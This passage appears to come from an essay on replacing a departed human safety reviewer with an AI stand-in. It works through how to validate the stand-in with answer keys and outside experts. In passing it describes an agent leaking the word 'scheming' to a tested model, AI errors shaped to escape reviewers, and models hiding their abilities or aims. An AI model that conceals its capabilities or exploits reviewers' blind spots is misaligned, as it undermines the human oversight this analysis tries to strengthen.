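1. The team should not rely on a stand-in until somebody has validated it, meaning shown that its verdicts are good enough.
2. Validating it takes someone who can tell good verdicts from bad ones on the questions D used to decide.
3. D was the only person on the team who could do that.
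4. D has gone.
5. So nobody on the team can validate the stand-in, and the team should not rely on it.

The argument is valid, but it applies equally to people. A manager who hires a successor after D has left can't judge the successor's verdicts either. Managers get by because a human candidate has a record elsewhere and former colleagues who can vouch for her, and because she makes familiar kinds of mistakes. An AI system's mistakes can be stranger. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that builds a test for scheming and puts the word "scheming" in the file name, where the model under test might see it. A reviewer might not think to look for that, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it.

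The team can remove the fourth premise by validating the stand-in while D is still there. D and the stand-in can judge the same 100 reports separately, as D and a human successor would during training. This is well worth doing, but if 20 of the reports are unsound and the stand-in catches all 20, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86%. At that rate, if the team then gave it 50 reports a week, ten of them unsound, it would miss about 70 unsound reports a year.

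The validation also goes out of date. D can approve the stand-in's verdicts on this year's models, but a company that releases a major model every four months will soon need it to judge behavior D never saw. If the developer updates the model the stand-in runs on, the team will be using a reviewer D hasn't validated. A sensible rule would make the approval expire after two releases or any such update, but renewing it takes somebody with judgement, and D may have left by then.

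Problems with known answers get around the second premise, because anyone can compare a verdict with an answer key. Old reports and planted flaws can serve as these problems if nobody has used them to build the stand-in, but they mostly test for familiar kinds of error. Developers train AI systems to produce work that human judges approve of, so Bowkis and colleagues expect the remaining errors to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. An answer key written by reviewers will tend to leave those errors out. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own agents, which can't work on a failure that is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

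The third premise is only that nobody else on the team has D's judgement, so the team can look outside. An expert at METR or a government institute could score the stand-in's verdicts on difficult cases and would have no reason to flatter the company. This is probably the strongest reply for a team that has already lost D. The company would have to show the outsider its transcripts and unreleased models, and the arrangement works much better if the contract is in place before anyone resigns. The outsider may not know which internal test everyone has stopped trusting. There are also few such experts, and if five companies rely on the same two, those two become key persons for the whole field.

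Together, the replies resolve the circularity for most of D's work, such as catching bugs and known flaws in a test. They help much less with judging whether a model is hiding its abilities or aims, because D's accuracy there was uncertain, outsiders disagree, and there are almost no known answers to check against. A team should keep two people on that question however good its AI system seems.

If D has already left and nobody has validated the stand-in, the coverage table should show no holder for second opinions. The team can still use the system to raise objections, but not to clear a report. In Chelate and Heuer's experiment, AI reviewers raised false alarms on 17% to 50% of correct analyses. At that rate, 40 sound reports a week would produce between 7 and 20 false alarms, and somebody has to have time to read them.
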